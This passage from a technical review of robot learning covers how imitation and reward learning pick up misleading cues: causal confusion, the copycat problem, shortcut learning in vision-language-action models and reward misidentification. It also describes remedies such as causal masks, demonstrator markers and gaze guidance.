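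Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path is much like comparing a corrected path with the robot's planned one. It has the same weakness, since a demonstration may stay further from both the table and the laptop, leaving it unclear which one the person meant. The prompt allows two clarified instructions in such cases and includes rules for choosing between objects. For instance, if a path goes high above the table and over the laptop, the language model should take "Stay away" to refer to the table, because the prompt treats distance from a flat laptop as horizontal distance. Under this rule, the model would misinterpret someone who lifts a cup higher over a laptop to protect the laptop.

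Hwang and colleagues tested six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing relation.

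Clarification improved the masks, but not in every respect:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

With vague instructions, the language model marked too many numbers as relevant. Clarifying the instructions removed many of the unnecessary ones but also a few that mattered. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the unmasked method trained on vague ones. Win rate is how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. This result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. In actual use, the most accurate round would not be known.

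### Giving a reason for a choice

A person can also explain a choice between two behaviours. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The choices alone cannot show whether size or colour matters to the person, but the explanation "because it is larger" shows that size does.

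The ReCouPLe method turns the reason for a preference into a direction in the space where a neural network represents behaviour. It splits the representation of each behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference and, in the stricter version, makes the remainder contribute about equally to both options. Colour should then end up in the remainder.

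The researchers tested this with simulated cubes by swapping the colours after training. When the task was to pick up the larger cube and the input was camera images, a model trained on two tasks without reasons predicted only 16.7% of preferences correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had evidently learned to rely on colour. With reasons, the stricter version reached 70.7% after training on two tasks and 96.0% after training on four.

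The network probably needed both the words and varied training tasks. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, which helped the network connect "larger" with size. If the larger cube had always been red, the network could have learned to associate the word with red. Variety alone was not enough, since the model without reasons had the same variety of tasks.

The method does not need a reason for every choice. In a version of the picking task without images, a model given reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was 78.3% accurate after the colour swap, compared with 54.0% for a model given none. However, all the reasons were synthetic and accurate, and the researchers expect people's reasons to be noisier.

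### When the language model assumes the wrong thing

In all these methods except ReCouPLe, what the robot learns depends partly on a language model's assumptions about what people usually want. Suppose the person in the coffee scene wants the cup close to the table and says "Careful!" while pulling it down. A language model could reasonably interpret this as worry about spilling coffee on the laptop. If the QuickLAP mask contains only the laptop, with the numbers from the first worked case, the laptop's weight rises by 0.25 and the table's by about a millionth.

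If the person repeats the correction and the language model produces the same mask each time, a hundred corrections would raise the table's weight by only 0.0001. Without any words, the all-at-once rule would have raised both weights by 0.2 after the first pull. So adding words can make the result worse if the mask is wrong. A better language model might not solve this, because protecting the laptop is a sensible guess.

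*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that a language model's common sense handles widely shared preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". In its user study, 12 people typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated the full method as better at understanding their intent than versions that could only add or only remove features. But the researchers had set the preferences in advance, and a language model's assumptions are most likely to be right for preferences like these, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from tissues.

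The same method uses words only to decide which features matter. Given "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", it ignores the request for a larger weight, whereas QuickLAP would try to estimate that weight.

A language model may also identify the right object but generalise too far or not far enough. Amin and colleagues found that how far it generalises can vary unpredictably, so the robot treats the wrong new situations as similar to the old one. Their system has no calibrated measure of confidence and does not abstain when unsure. They suggest a later version could ask the user.

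## Why imitation learners act on the wrong cue

When a language model picks out the wrong object, a person can read its answer and spot the mistake, but a policy trained by behavioural cloning gives no such answer to check. The policy predicts an expert's next action from everything its cameras and sensors record, and anything in the recording that improves the prediction may come to control the robot's actions.

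### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues give the example of two driving policies trained on the same recordings of a human driver. The first policy's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second policy's images have the dashboard masked. Both policies fit the recordings well, but on the road the second brakes for pedestrians, while the first brakes only if the light is already on. De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion because the first policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. A typical symptom is that a policy with more information performs worse.

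The light predicts braking because the past affects both. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, so a driver who was braking will probably keep braking. The earlier braking also turned on the light. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, since they are common causes of the light and the driver's next action. They call the light, which has no influence on the driver, a nuisance variable.

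If someone switched the light on by hand as an experiment, the driver would not brake. In the notation of causal inference, P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)), the probability when someone sets the light, is no higher than usual. Recordings of the driver only show the first probability. Once the policy is driving, its own actions set the light, so the correlation it learned no longer gives any information about pedestrians.

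Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver switches between braking and not braking 20 times. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will match the driver in every frame except the 20 switches, so it is right 98% of the time. But when the policy drives, the car starts with the brake and the light off, and the policy never brakes because the light only comes on after braking.

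### The first experiments

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues tested whether adding this kind of information makes policies worse. They used MountainCar (in which a weak car must climb out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among the sensor readings or a small symbol on the game screen. The other policy received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered game images.

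The policies had identical networks and learned from the same demonstrations. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted unseen expert actions better but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tasks. For a more natural case, they pointed to an experiment by another group in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared driving policies with and without a history of the car's own positions:

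| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions. The policy with history predicted them better than the one without, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5.72 for the policy with history and 2.55 for the one without.

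### The copycat problem

Even without seeing a brake light, a driving policy can infer roughly which pedal the driver was just pressing, because two successive images show whether the car is moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the term "copycat problem" for policies that recover the expert's previous action in this way and repeat it. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observation history reveals the earlier ones. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, a policy that repeats the last action makes only one mistake in the recording, when the light turns green, but in a real car it would never move off.

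One study tested whether policies trained to imitate an expert, called clones, were copying previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. The clones received joint positions from two successive moments but no velocities. For each task, the researchers trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. If a clone was copying, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and this was true in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper and about a fortieth on a simulated humanoid. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move.

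Even so, history improved the reward in five of the six tasks. Controlling a walking robot requires information about its velocity, which a single set of joint positions doesn't reveal. The copying showed up as a gap between the clone and the expert. On the walker, the expert scored 2,428, the clone with history scored 592, and the clone without history scored 363. A policy can therefore have the copycat problem even if it doesn't do worse with more information.

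Copying the previous action can even score better in training than driving well. In the 1,000-frame recording, suppose another policy responds to the road and brakes safely, but on average a frame and a half earlier or later than the driver did, because people's reactions vary. Over 20 changes, it gets 30 frames wrong and scores 97%, one point below the copying policy, which never brakes. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in general, training favors copying when the share of frames in which copying fails, here 2%, is smaller than the prediction error of the best-performing policy, here 3%. The paper acknowledges that this argument is not fully rigorous. A third policy that uses both the road and the previous action might predict better than either and still drive well.

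The problem persists in driving research. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes earlier work in which a simple network that relied on the car's own motion did better than elaborate planners. This can happen when the test uses recorded drives, because a car usually continues its recent motion for the next few seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test from real recordings that keeps the first second of each drive but changes the destination, so that continuing the motion is often wrong.

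### A wrong cause or an unfamiliar situation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis and attribute these failures to covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so one mistake can lead it into situations the expert rarely or never entered, where further mistakes are more likely.

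They object that the supposed confounder in the causal account is not hidden. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy could observe all the relevant variables, so the probability of an action given what the expert saw equals its probability if someone had set those observations experimentally. Cloning would then find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation.

If half of the 20 changes in the braking example are from driving to braking, the recording contains ten frames in which the driver brakes with a hazard ahead and the light off, and ten in which the driver releases the brake with the road clear and the light on. In all 20, the driver's action matches the road and not the light. The recording therefore does distinguish the two cues, but only in 2% of its frames. In the coffee scene, by contrast, every correction changed two features together, so a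 hundred more corrections like those would not have shown which feature the person meant.

Covariate shift also explains why a small error rate can lead to many mistakes. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of a task's T steps, the first mistake can come at any step, and the policy may then be wrong for all remaining steps. The total error can therefore grow as T²ε. With ε = 1% and T = 100, this bound is 100, so the policy could be wrong at every step. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected total would be Tε, or one. The brake-light policy is close to the worst case because failing to brake keeps the light off, which causes the next failure.

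Spencer and colleagues separate three levels of difficulty:

- If the policy can reproduce the expert exactly, more data is enough.
- If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every state the policy will reach, the error grows only in proportion to T, multiplied by a constant for how unevenly the demonstrations cover those states.
- If the expert never visits some of those states, the error can grow as T² unless the expert is available to give further guidance.

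Spencer and colleagues found that standard benchmarks mostly belong to the first level. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on a running robot against 4,487. They also used stronger optimisation and different kinds of model to repeat earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results. But these results do not count against Wen and colleagues' evidence of copying, because the robots in Wen and colleagues' experiments had no velocity readings, and Spencer and colleagues say that missing information makes imitation harder.

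Later evidence mostly suggests that imitation learners act on the wrong cue because they see too few informative examples. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) studied policies that learn from recorded actions and rewards. They built datasets in which only rare frames contradicted a misleading cue. Causal confusion declined during training even when they sampled frames at random, and it declined faster when they favoured frames the model was uncertain about. They suggest that the confusion may come mainly from the optimisation procedure, which fits common cases first.

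Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that training a policy to track the right variable can make it perform worse. Their simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons that changed places in every trial, so it needed to keep track of how many it had pressed. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for predicting this number. The network became more accurate on unseen expert trials, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had presumably inferred the count from patterns in how experts press buttons, which disappeared once the robot hesitated or missed. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is training data that covers too few of the possible histories, especially those that include mistakes and recoveries.

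The same study suggests why some newer robots avoid the worst copying of their last action. Many now predict a long run of future actions at once, and repeating the last action is a poor guess for a long run, though a good one for the next moment. When the policy predicted only ten actions, its error in tracking the button presses was 7.2 times higher on its own attempts than on expert trials, compared with 2.9 times higher when it predicted 50.

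The two diagnoses are compatible on the main point, since de Haan and colleagues also say that the wrong cue is harmful because the data shifts. The causal account identifies which cue will fail when the policy takes over. Spencer and colleagues explain why the failure grows and why the right additional data may be enough to prevent it.

### When the expert knows something the policy cannot observe

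Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal account is right when the confounder is hidden. Unlimited data would not help then. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) includes such a task, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a windy maze. The imitator cannot observe which way its body is facing, and the wind disturbs its compass reading. A policy that relies on the compass steers into walls when the wind changes direction. Policies that leave the compass out can learn to use position, joint angles and velocities instead.

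Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a system whose records omit holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Shao also considers experts who know some of what the records omit. People who correct robots often have such knowledge. Someone may stop a robot's arm because they hear a child coming, but a robot without a microphone could only connect the correction with something else it had measured at that moment.

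### Viewpoints and backgrounds in robot datasets

Mark and colleagues note that the most successful robot policies usually act on the current image alone or on a short window of recent ones. This makes the copycat problem less likely, but a single image still contains many misleading cues. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among them. Robotics papers usually call reliance on these cues shortcut learning.

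*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a real bookshelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared with horizontal pulls. When the researchers kept the background white and put a book on top, the robot often pulled horizontally anyway and the upper book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials. One automatic method for finding the cause of the failures identified the stacked book, because that was what distinguished the failed trials from the successful ones. The actual cause was the white background, which was present in both the failed and the successful trials.

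The problem also affects much larger datasets. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories, is a common source of training data for vision-language-action models. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on it. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke. The two tasks come from different parts of the collection. The policies had apparently learned to recognise which part a scene came from and to carry out a task from that part.

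Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets in the collection. Each had far less variety than the datasets used to train vision models, and the 27 overlapped little with one another. A laboratory typically records a few tasks with its own robot and camera positions, so the viewpoint identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task.

They derive a formula for the strength of this link in the simplest case, a collection of two equally large halves that share no tasks or viewpoints. The formula uses entropy, which measures variety in bits. Entropy is 0 for a single option, 1 for two equally common options, and 3 for eight. In the formula, C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each half.

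A viewpoint identifies which half an example came from, and this gives 1 bit of information about the task. The entropy of the tasks in the whole collection is 1 bit for the choice of half, plus the average entropy within the halves. The same holds for viewpoints. Doubling the shared information and dividing by the two total entropies gives:

normalised mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

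The result is 1 if viewpoint and task determine each other completely, and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Equally common options in each half | C | 4 / (C + 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one viewpoint | 0 | 1 |
| Two tasks, two viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 |
| Eight tasks, eight viewpoints | 12 | 0.25 |

More variety lowers the score only because the policy has more to learn within each half, which makes the viewpoint's share smaller. The viewpoint still provides exactly 1 bit about the task in every row. Overlap between the halves reduces the information the viewpoint provides. If one of the two tasks in the second row appeared in both halves, the viewpoint would provide only half a bit and the score would fall to about 0.29.

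The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints are unrelated within each half. Xing and colleagues broke this assumption by giving every task its own viewpoint, so that each viewpoint identified a single task. One policy's success rate on new combinations then fell to zero, even though the number of viewpoints had increased from two to ten.

The researchers also demonstrated the effect on a real arm with π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with swapped combinations. The researchers suggest that policies follow the image rather than the instruction because images differ much more between laboratories than instructions do, and networks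 tend to learn larger and simpler differences first. They did not identify which cues the policies trained on the full collection rely on.

### Why some models resist the same cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) found that models trained on the same dataset do not all make the same mistake, so the dataset is not the whole explanation. They trained several vision-language-action models on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints and counted how often each robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction. In a second simulator, they used background colour as the cue.

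| Model | Followed the viewpoint | Followed the background | Success with swapped viewpoints | Success with original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA, action component untrained at the start | 17% | 100% | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLA-V1 (older backbone) | 45% | 100% | 4% | 37% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | Not tested | 0% | 50% |
| π0 | 99% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66% |

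SmolVLA never followed the wrong cue in these simulations, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. It still completed only 10% of the tasks with swapped viewpoints, so avoiding the wrong cue did not mean it could do the task. On a real robot, however, it followed the wrong cues in 27.5% of trials when the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both pointed to the wrong task.

Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the backbone (the pretrained vision-language model inside the policy) and earlier training on robot actions both matter. The table only partly separates these two influences. SmolVLA-V1 has a different backbone, but changing the backbone may also have removed the benefit of SmolVLA's action training. It followed the viewpoint more often than the SmolVLA that started without that training, 45% against 17%, but the three runs of each model varied by almost 30 percentage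 points. The evidence is clearer for two other backbones in the same design. The backbone of π0 made the policy the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of all the backbones but still produced a policy with a high shortcut rate.

The researchers also found a way to predict the mistake without running the robot. They give the model an instruction with the wrong viewpoint and record h, the average internal activity from which it will produce an action. They compare h with two reference points from the training combinations. One, c_task, shares the instruction, and the other, c_cue, shares the viewpoint. The action margin is:

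m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Suppose the reference points are 4 units apart, and h is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue. The margin is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the positive sign means the model is preparing an action that fits the viewpoint. If the distances were reversed, the margin would be −0.5. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot followed the viewpoint. In roughly nine out of ten pairs of combinations, the robot followed the viewpoint more often in the one with the higher margin.

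Gerigk and colleagues traced where the mistake arises by blocking parts of the network one layer at a time. In the models they examined, the image pushed the action towards the task associated with the viewpoint in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In models prone to shortcuts, this later correction was weak or went the wrong way. The misleading cue may therefore still affect a robust model's early layers, with the instruction overriding it later. All of these experiments used pairs of tasks, and calculating the margin requires someone to suspect a particular cue and construct the swapped examples.

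### When the training data are corrections

Corrections can provide the examples that demonstrations lack. When an expert drives, the next action is usually the same as the previous one. At the start of a correction, the previous action was the machine's and the person steps in to do something different, so copying the previous action is almost always wrong.

DAgger, a widely used method, collects data like this systematically. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner trains on the enlarged dataset. Suppose the brake-light policy drives towards a pedestrian for three seconds, and the expert labels ten frames a second with "brake". This adds 30 frames with a hazard ahead and the light off to the ten in the original recording.

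A correction is less informative if the person presses the brake themselves, because the light comes on and, from the second frame onwards, again matches what they are doing. The same three seconds would then provide one informative frame and 29 in which copying the light works. Pushing a robot arm is similar, because the person changes the motion as well as commenting on it. A system that clones everything a person does after taking over could therefore learn to copy again, unless it gives the first moments extra weight.

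In Wen and colleagues' walker task, behavioral cloning with history scored 592. DAgger scored 701 after 100 expert queries and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. On the humanoid task, DAgger scored only 812 after 500,000 queries, against the expert's 4,963. The experts were computer policies, which can answer many queries without tiring. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person would have to supply quick, demanding control inputs without feeling their effect, while the learner stayed in control.

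Corrections also don't stop a machine from relying on a cue that its actions leave unchanged. If a robot always sees one task from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B, corrections made in the same two arrangements will preserve the link between task and viewpoint. The person would need to correct the robot in a new arrangement to break that link, just as moving the laptop off its stand separated the table from the laptop in the coffee scene.

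### The same failure in learned rewards

Learning a reward instead of a policy does not prevent the mistake. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts unseen preferences well, but a policy trained to maximise it performs badly by the true reward. They found it in three tasks, including the one where the feeding robot moved a spoon behind a patient's head.

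In another task, a simulated arm had to reach for a target. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of unseen preferences correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it at high speed. It reached the target in 10% of trials, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward scored the spinning at 45 and the successful policy's behaviour at 3, so the spinning policy had not failed to maximise it. In a third task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of trials, against 97% with the true reward.

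The spinning came from a slight correlation. In the training data, good attempts at reaching involved a little more joint speed, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 point and each unit of speed is worth 0.01. At the ordinary speed of 5, speed adds 0.05 points, which hardly affects any comparison. At a speed of 500, it adds 5 points, so the policy can score higher by spinning than by reaching the target. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward steers it towards situations where the reward is wrong, whereas a cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident.

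Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help the feeding robot, because its reward used a relevant input, the position of the spoon, in the wrong way.

More accurate predictions did not guarantee better behaviour either. Adding some kinds of noise to the preferences made the resulting policy much worse, even though the learned reward predicted unseen preferences as well as before or better. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

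Hiding a relevant feature had the largest effect on the feeding task. When the learned reward included information about the food on the spoon, the robot succeeded in 97% of trials. Without that information, it brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the preferences but not to do the task. The preferences in these experiments came from a formula and compared whole paths, so the results don't show how often rewards learned from people's corrections go wrong in the same way.

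## Separating causes from correlates in imitation learning

Someone who knows that a driving policy relies on the dashboard brake light can cover the light. Usually nobody knows which input the policy wrongly relies on, and de Haan and colleagues note that one cannot, in general, infer causes from observations alone. Remedies therefore add information that the demonstrations lack, which may come from an experiment, from the person giving the demonstrations, or from a designer's decision about what the policy should ignore.

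### Trying out policies that ignore different inputs

De Haan and colleagues begin by training one network to act under every possible guess about which inputs matter. A guess takes the form of a mask G, a list with a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each one it must ignore. At each training step, the method picks a mask at random, sets the ignored inputs to zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the rest:

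predicted action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish an input whose value is zero from one that the mask hides. The result is a graph-parameterised policy. Each mask represents a causal graph of what influences the expert, and choosing a mask selects the policy for that graph.

Several of these policies may predict the recordings well, so the next step is to test them. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, which is over a billion for the 30 numbers that described each frame of Pong. To avoid trying them all, the method gives each input one weight and assumes that the effects of the inputs add up. It then searches as follows:

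1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights. The weights start at zero, so all masks are equally likely at first.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks and rewards so far, and return to step 1.
4. After a set number of episodes, keep the most probable mask.

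Suppose a simulated car earns 10 points when its policy uses only the road, 2 when it uses the road and the brake light, and 0 when it uses the light alone or neither. After one trial of each mask, the regression gives the road a weight of 6 and the light a weight of −4, so the most probable mask keeps the road and drops the light.

This search needs a score for each episode, and it has to let bad policies act, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a public road. The alternative is to run a mixture of the masked policies, find the states where they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The method then scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. For example, the road policy and the light policy disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the light is still off. On an empty road with the light off, both keep driving, so the expert's answer wouldn't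 help choose between them.

Both versions identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, where the researchers had added the expert's previous action to the inputs. The version that runs policies needed tens of episodes to nearly match a policy that never saw the previous action. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The expert-query version did better than DAgger with far fewer queries, and DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

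Most of the benefit came from the testing. The same network with no inputs masked did better than ordinary cloning on these two tasks but significantly worse than the policies the search found.

On the Atari games, expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. A policy could match most of the expert's moves in Pong and still miss the ball. Running policies improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it eliminated the disadvantage caused by the planted cue.

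A mask can remove a cue only if that cue has its own input. In an image, every object is spread over many pixels, so the researchers first used a β-VAE, a network trained to compress each image into a few numbers, each ideally describing a separate aspect of the scene. This compression lowered performance somewhat. To test how much the separation mattered, they blended MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input contained some of the previous action. Blending lowered the score from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better) with 20 expert queries, but only from −137 to −145 with 30 episodes of running policies.

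### Varying where demonstrations start

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of experiment, which needs neither rewards nor extra questions. The experimenter sets the starting state at random before each demonstration. The expert has not yet acted in the first frame, so a cue that records the expert's past actions should be unrelated to the starting state.

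For each number in the compressed first image, their algorithm looks for some part of the starting state, such as the angle of a pole, that is statistically related both to that number and to one of the expert's next few actions. If it finds none, it masks the number in every frame. Ordinary behavioural cloning then trains the policy on the remaining numbers.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely does not mask anything that influences the expert. If the expert responds to an observation, and the observation reflects the state, the state must be related to both the observation and the action. They assume that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a fixed number of steps, and ignores anything that does not reflect the underlying state. The random starts must also cover the possible states, because if every demonstration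 began in the same position, nothing would vary and every input would look irrelevant.

Even with this guarantee, the algorithm can keep some misleading inputs. Suppose a robot learns from a person how to pick up a cup that casts a shadow. The cup's starting position affects both the shadow and the person's reach, so the algorithm would keep the shadow as an input even if the person never looked at it. A robot that reached for the shadow would miss the cup when someone moved the lamp.

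The researchers tested the method on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Reacher (a two-jointed arm), with the previous action displayed in a corner of each image. The experts were computer controllers. Masking did much better than plain cloning on both tasks, and on CartPole it came close to cloning from images with the cue painted over by hand. On Reacher it fell short of that, probably because the compressed numbers still mixed the cue with useful information.

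### Markers and spoken descriptions

Someone who demonstrates a task usually knows which objects matter, so the robot could learn this directly from them. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have people stick small printed markers on the relevant objects and describe what they are doing as they guide the arm, for example "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the markers. A vision model finds the objects the person marked or mentioned, and the system blacks out the rest of the image.

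In the first phase of training, the policy learns from the blacked-out images, and part of its internal representation has to reproduce the positions of the markers. The rest can represent things markers cannot measure, such as whether a light is on. In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same representation from the full images. The finished robot uses the second network, so it needs no markers or speech. The system also paints the markers out of the training images, since the robot could otherwise learn to look for them.

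The researchers tested CIVIL on a Franka arm, planting misleading objects in the demonstrations. A yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a bowl always stood in front of the cup it had to pick up. In the tests, they broke these pairings. After 10 or 20 expert demonstrations per task, CIVIL succeeded more often in all four tasks than a method that used language instructions and one that used outlines of the relevant objects. The outline method succeeded in fewer than 15% of trials on every task. It also had to find the objects while the robot was working, and often lost them when the gripper touched them.

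Ten students, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, then taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about nine demonstrations in five minutes with markers and speech, and about 11 in five minutes without. Dai and colleagues pooled the data and trained each method on samples representing seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and plain cloning in about 40%. Each figure comes from nine arrangements of the objects, with three trained policies per method. For these teachers, explaining the task was a better use of time than giving two more demonstrations.

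This study is weaker evidence about spurious correlates because the irrelevant objects were placed at random, so none of them consistently accompanied the cup or the coffee machine. Plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL, even though the cup always started in the same position. The plain policy may have had too few demonstrations to learn to ignore clutter.

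In simulation, CIVIL nearly always picked up a block from the middle of the table after training on 120 demonstrations with the block at the sides. The other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also learned from extra images of random arrangements, labelled with the block's position, and some of its advantage probably came from these images.

The method also depends on people mentioning or marking everything that matters. Someone might steer a cup around a laptop while saying only "pick up the cup". If they did not mark the laptop either, the system would black it out, and the policy could not learn why the path curved. A marker also cannot show which property of an object mattered, such as its colour or size.

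### Following the demonstrator's eyes

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records a demonstrator's gaze as they work and trains the policy to concentrate on the same parts of the image, so the demonstrator doesn't have to explain what they look at. Each frame gets a blurred spot where the person was looking, plus fainter, wider spots where they looked just before and just after. Later glances are useful because people often look at an object shortly before they need it.

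The training loss compares this gaze map with a map of how strongly each region of the image activates the network's last visual layer:

total loss = cloning loss + λ × mean squared difference between the two maps

The number λ sets how closely the policy must follow the person's gaze. As with CIVIL, the finished policy needs only the images.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They trained policies on the ordinary images and on images that also displayed the player's previous action. One comparison was with OREO, a 2021 object-dropout method. OREO uses a network to assign each part of an image one of a fixed set of codes, then picks codes at random and hides every part that has them. This hides whole objects, making it harder for the policy to depend on any one of them.

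| Method | Gain over plain cloning, ordinary images | Gain over plain cloning, previous action shown | Score lost when the previous action is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | | | 30% |
| Object dropout | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| Both combined | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24% |

The figures are averages over the 15 games. Object dropout produced better players than plain cloning, but the misleading cue lowered their scores by as large a proportion. This fits the view of Pfrommer and colleagues that the method weakens a policy's attention to a nuisance without eliminating it. Gaze gave some protection against the cue, but most of the drop in score remained.

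In a driving simulator, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on 200 demonstrations totaling 71 minutes. GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% in new combinations of weather and lighting. In the two Atari games where they tried using less gaze data, a fifth of it was enough for reasonable results.

The method assumes that a change in a misleading cue would not change where the person looks. The researchers acknowledge that even experts get distracted. In their study, they told people to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which someone was distracted or performed badly. They also seem to have added the previous action to the images after the games were played, in which case no player could have looked at it. A driver on a real road, by contrast, glances at the dashboard and many other things that have no bearing on when to brake.

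Gaze can miss causes too, since people notice some things in their peripheral vision. It also shows only a location, so it cannot separate a cup's colour from its size. GABRIL is also not designed for the copycat problem.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

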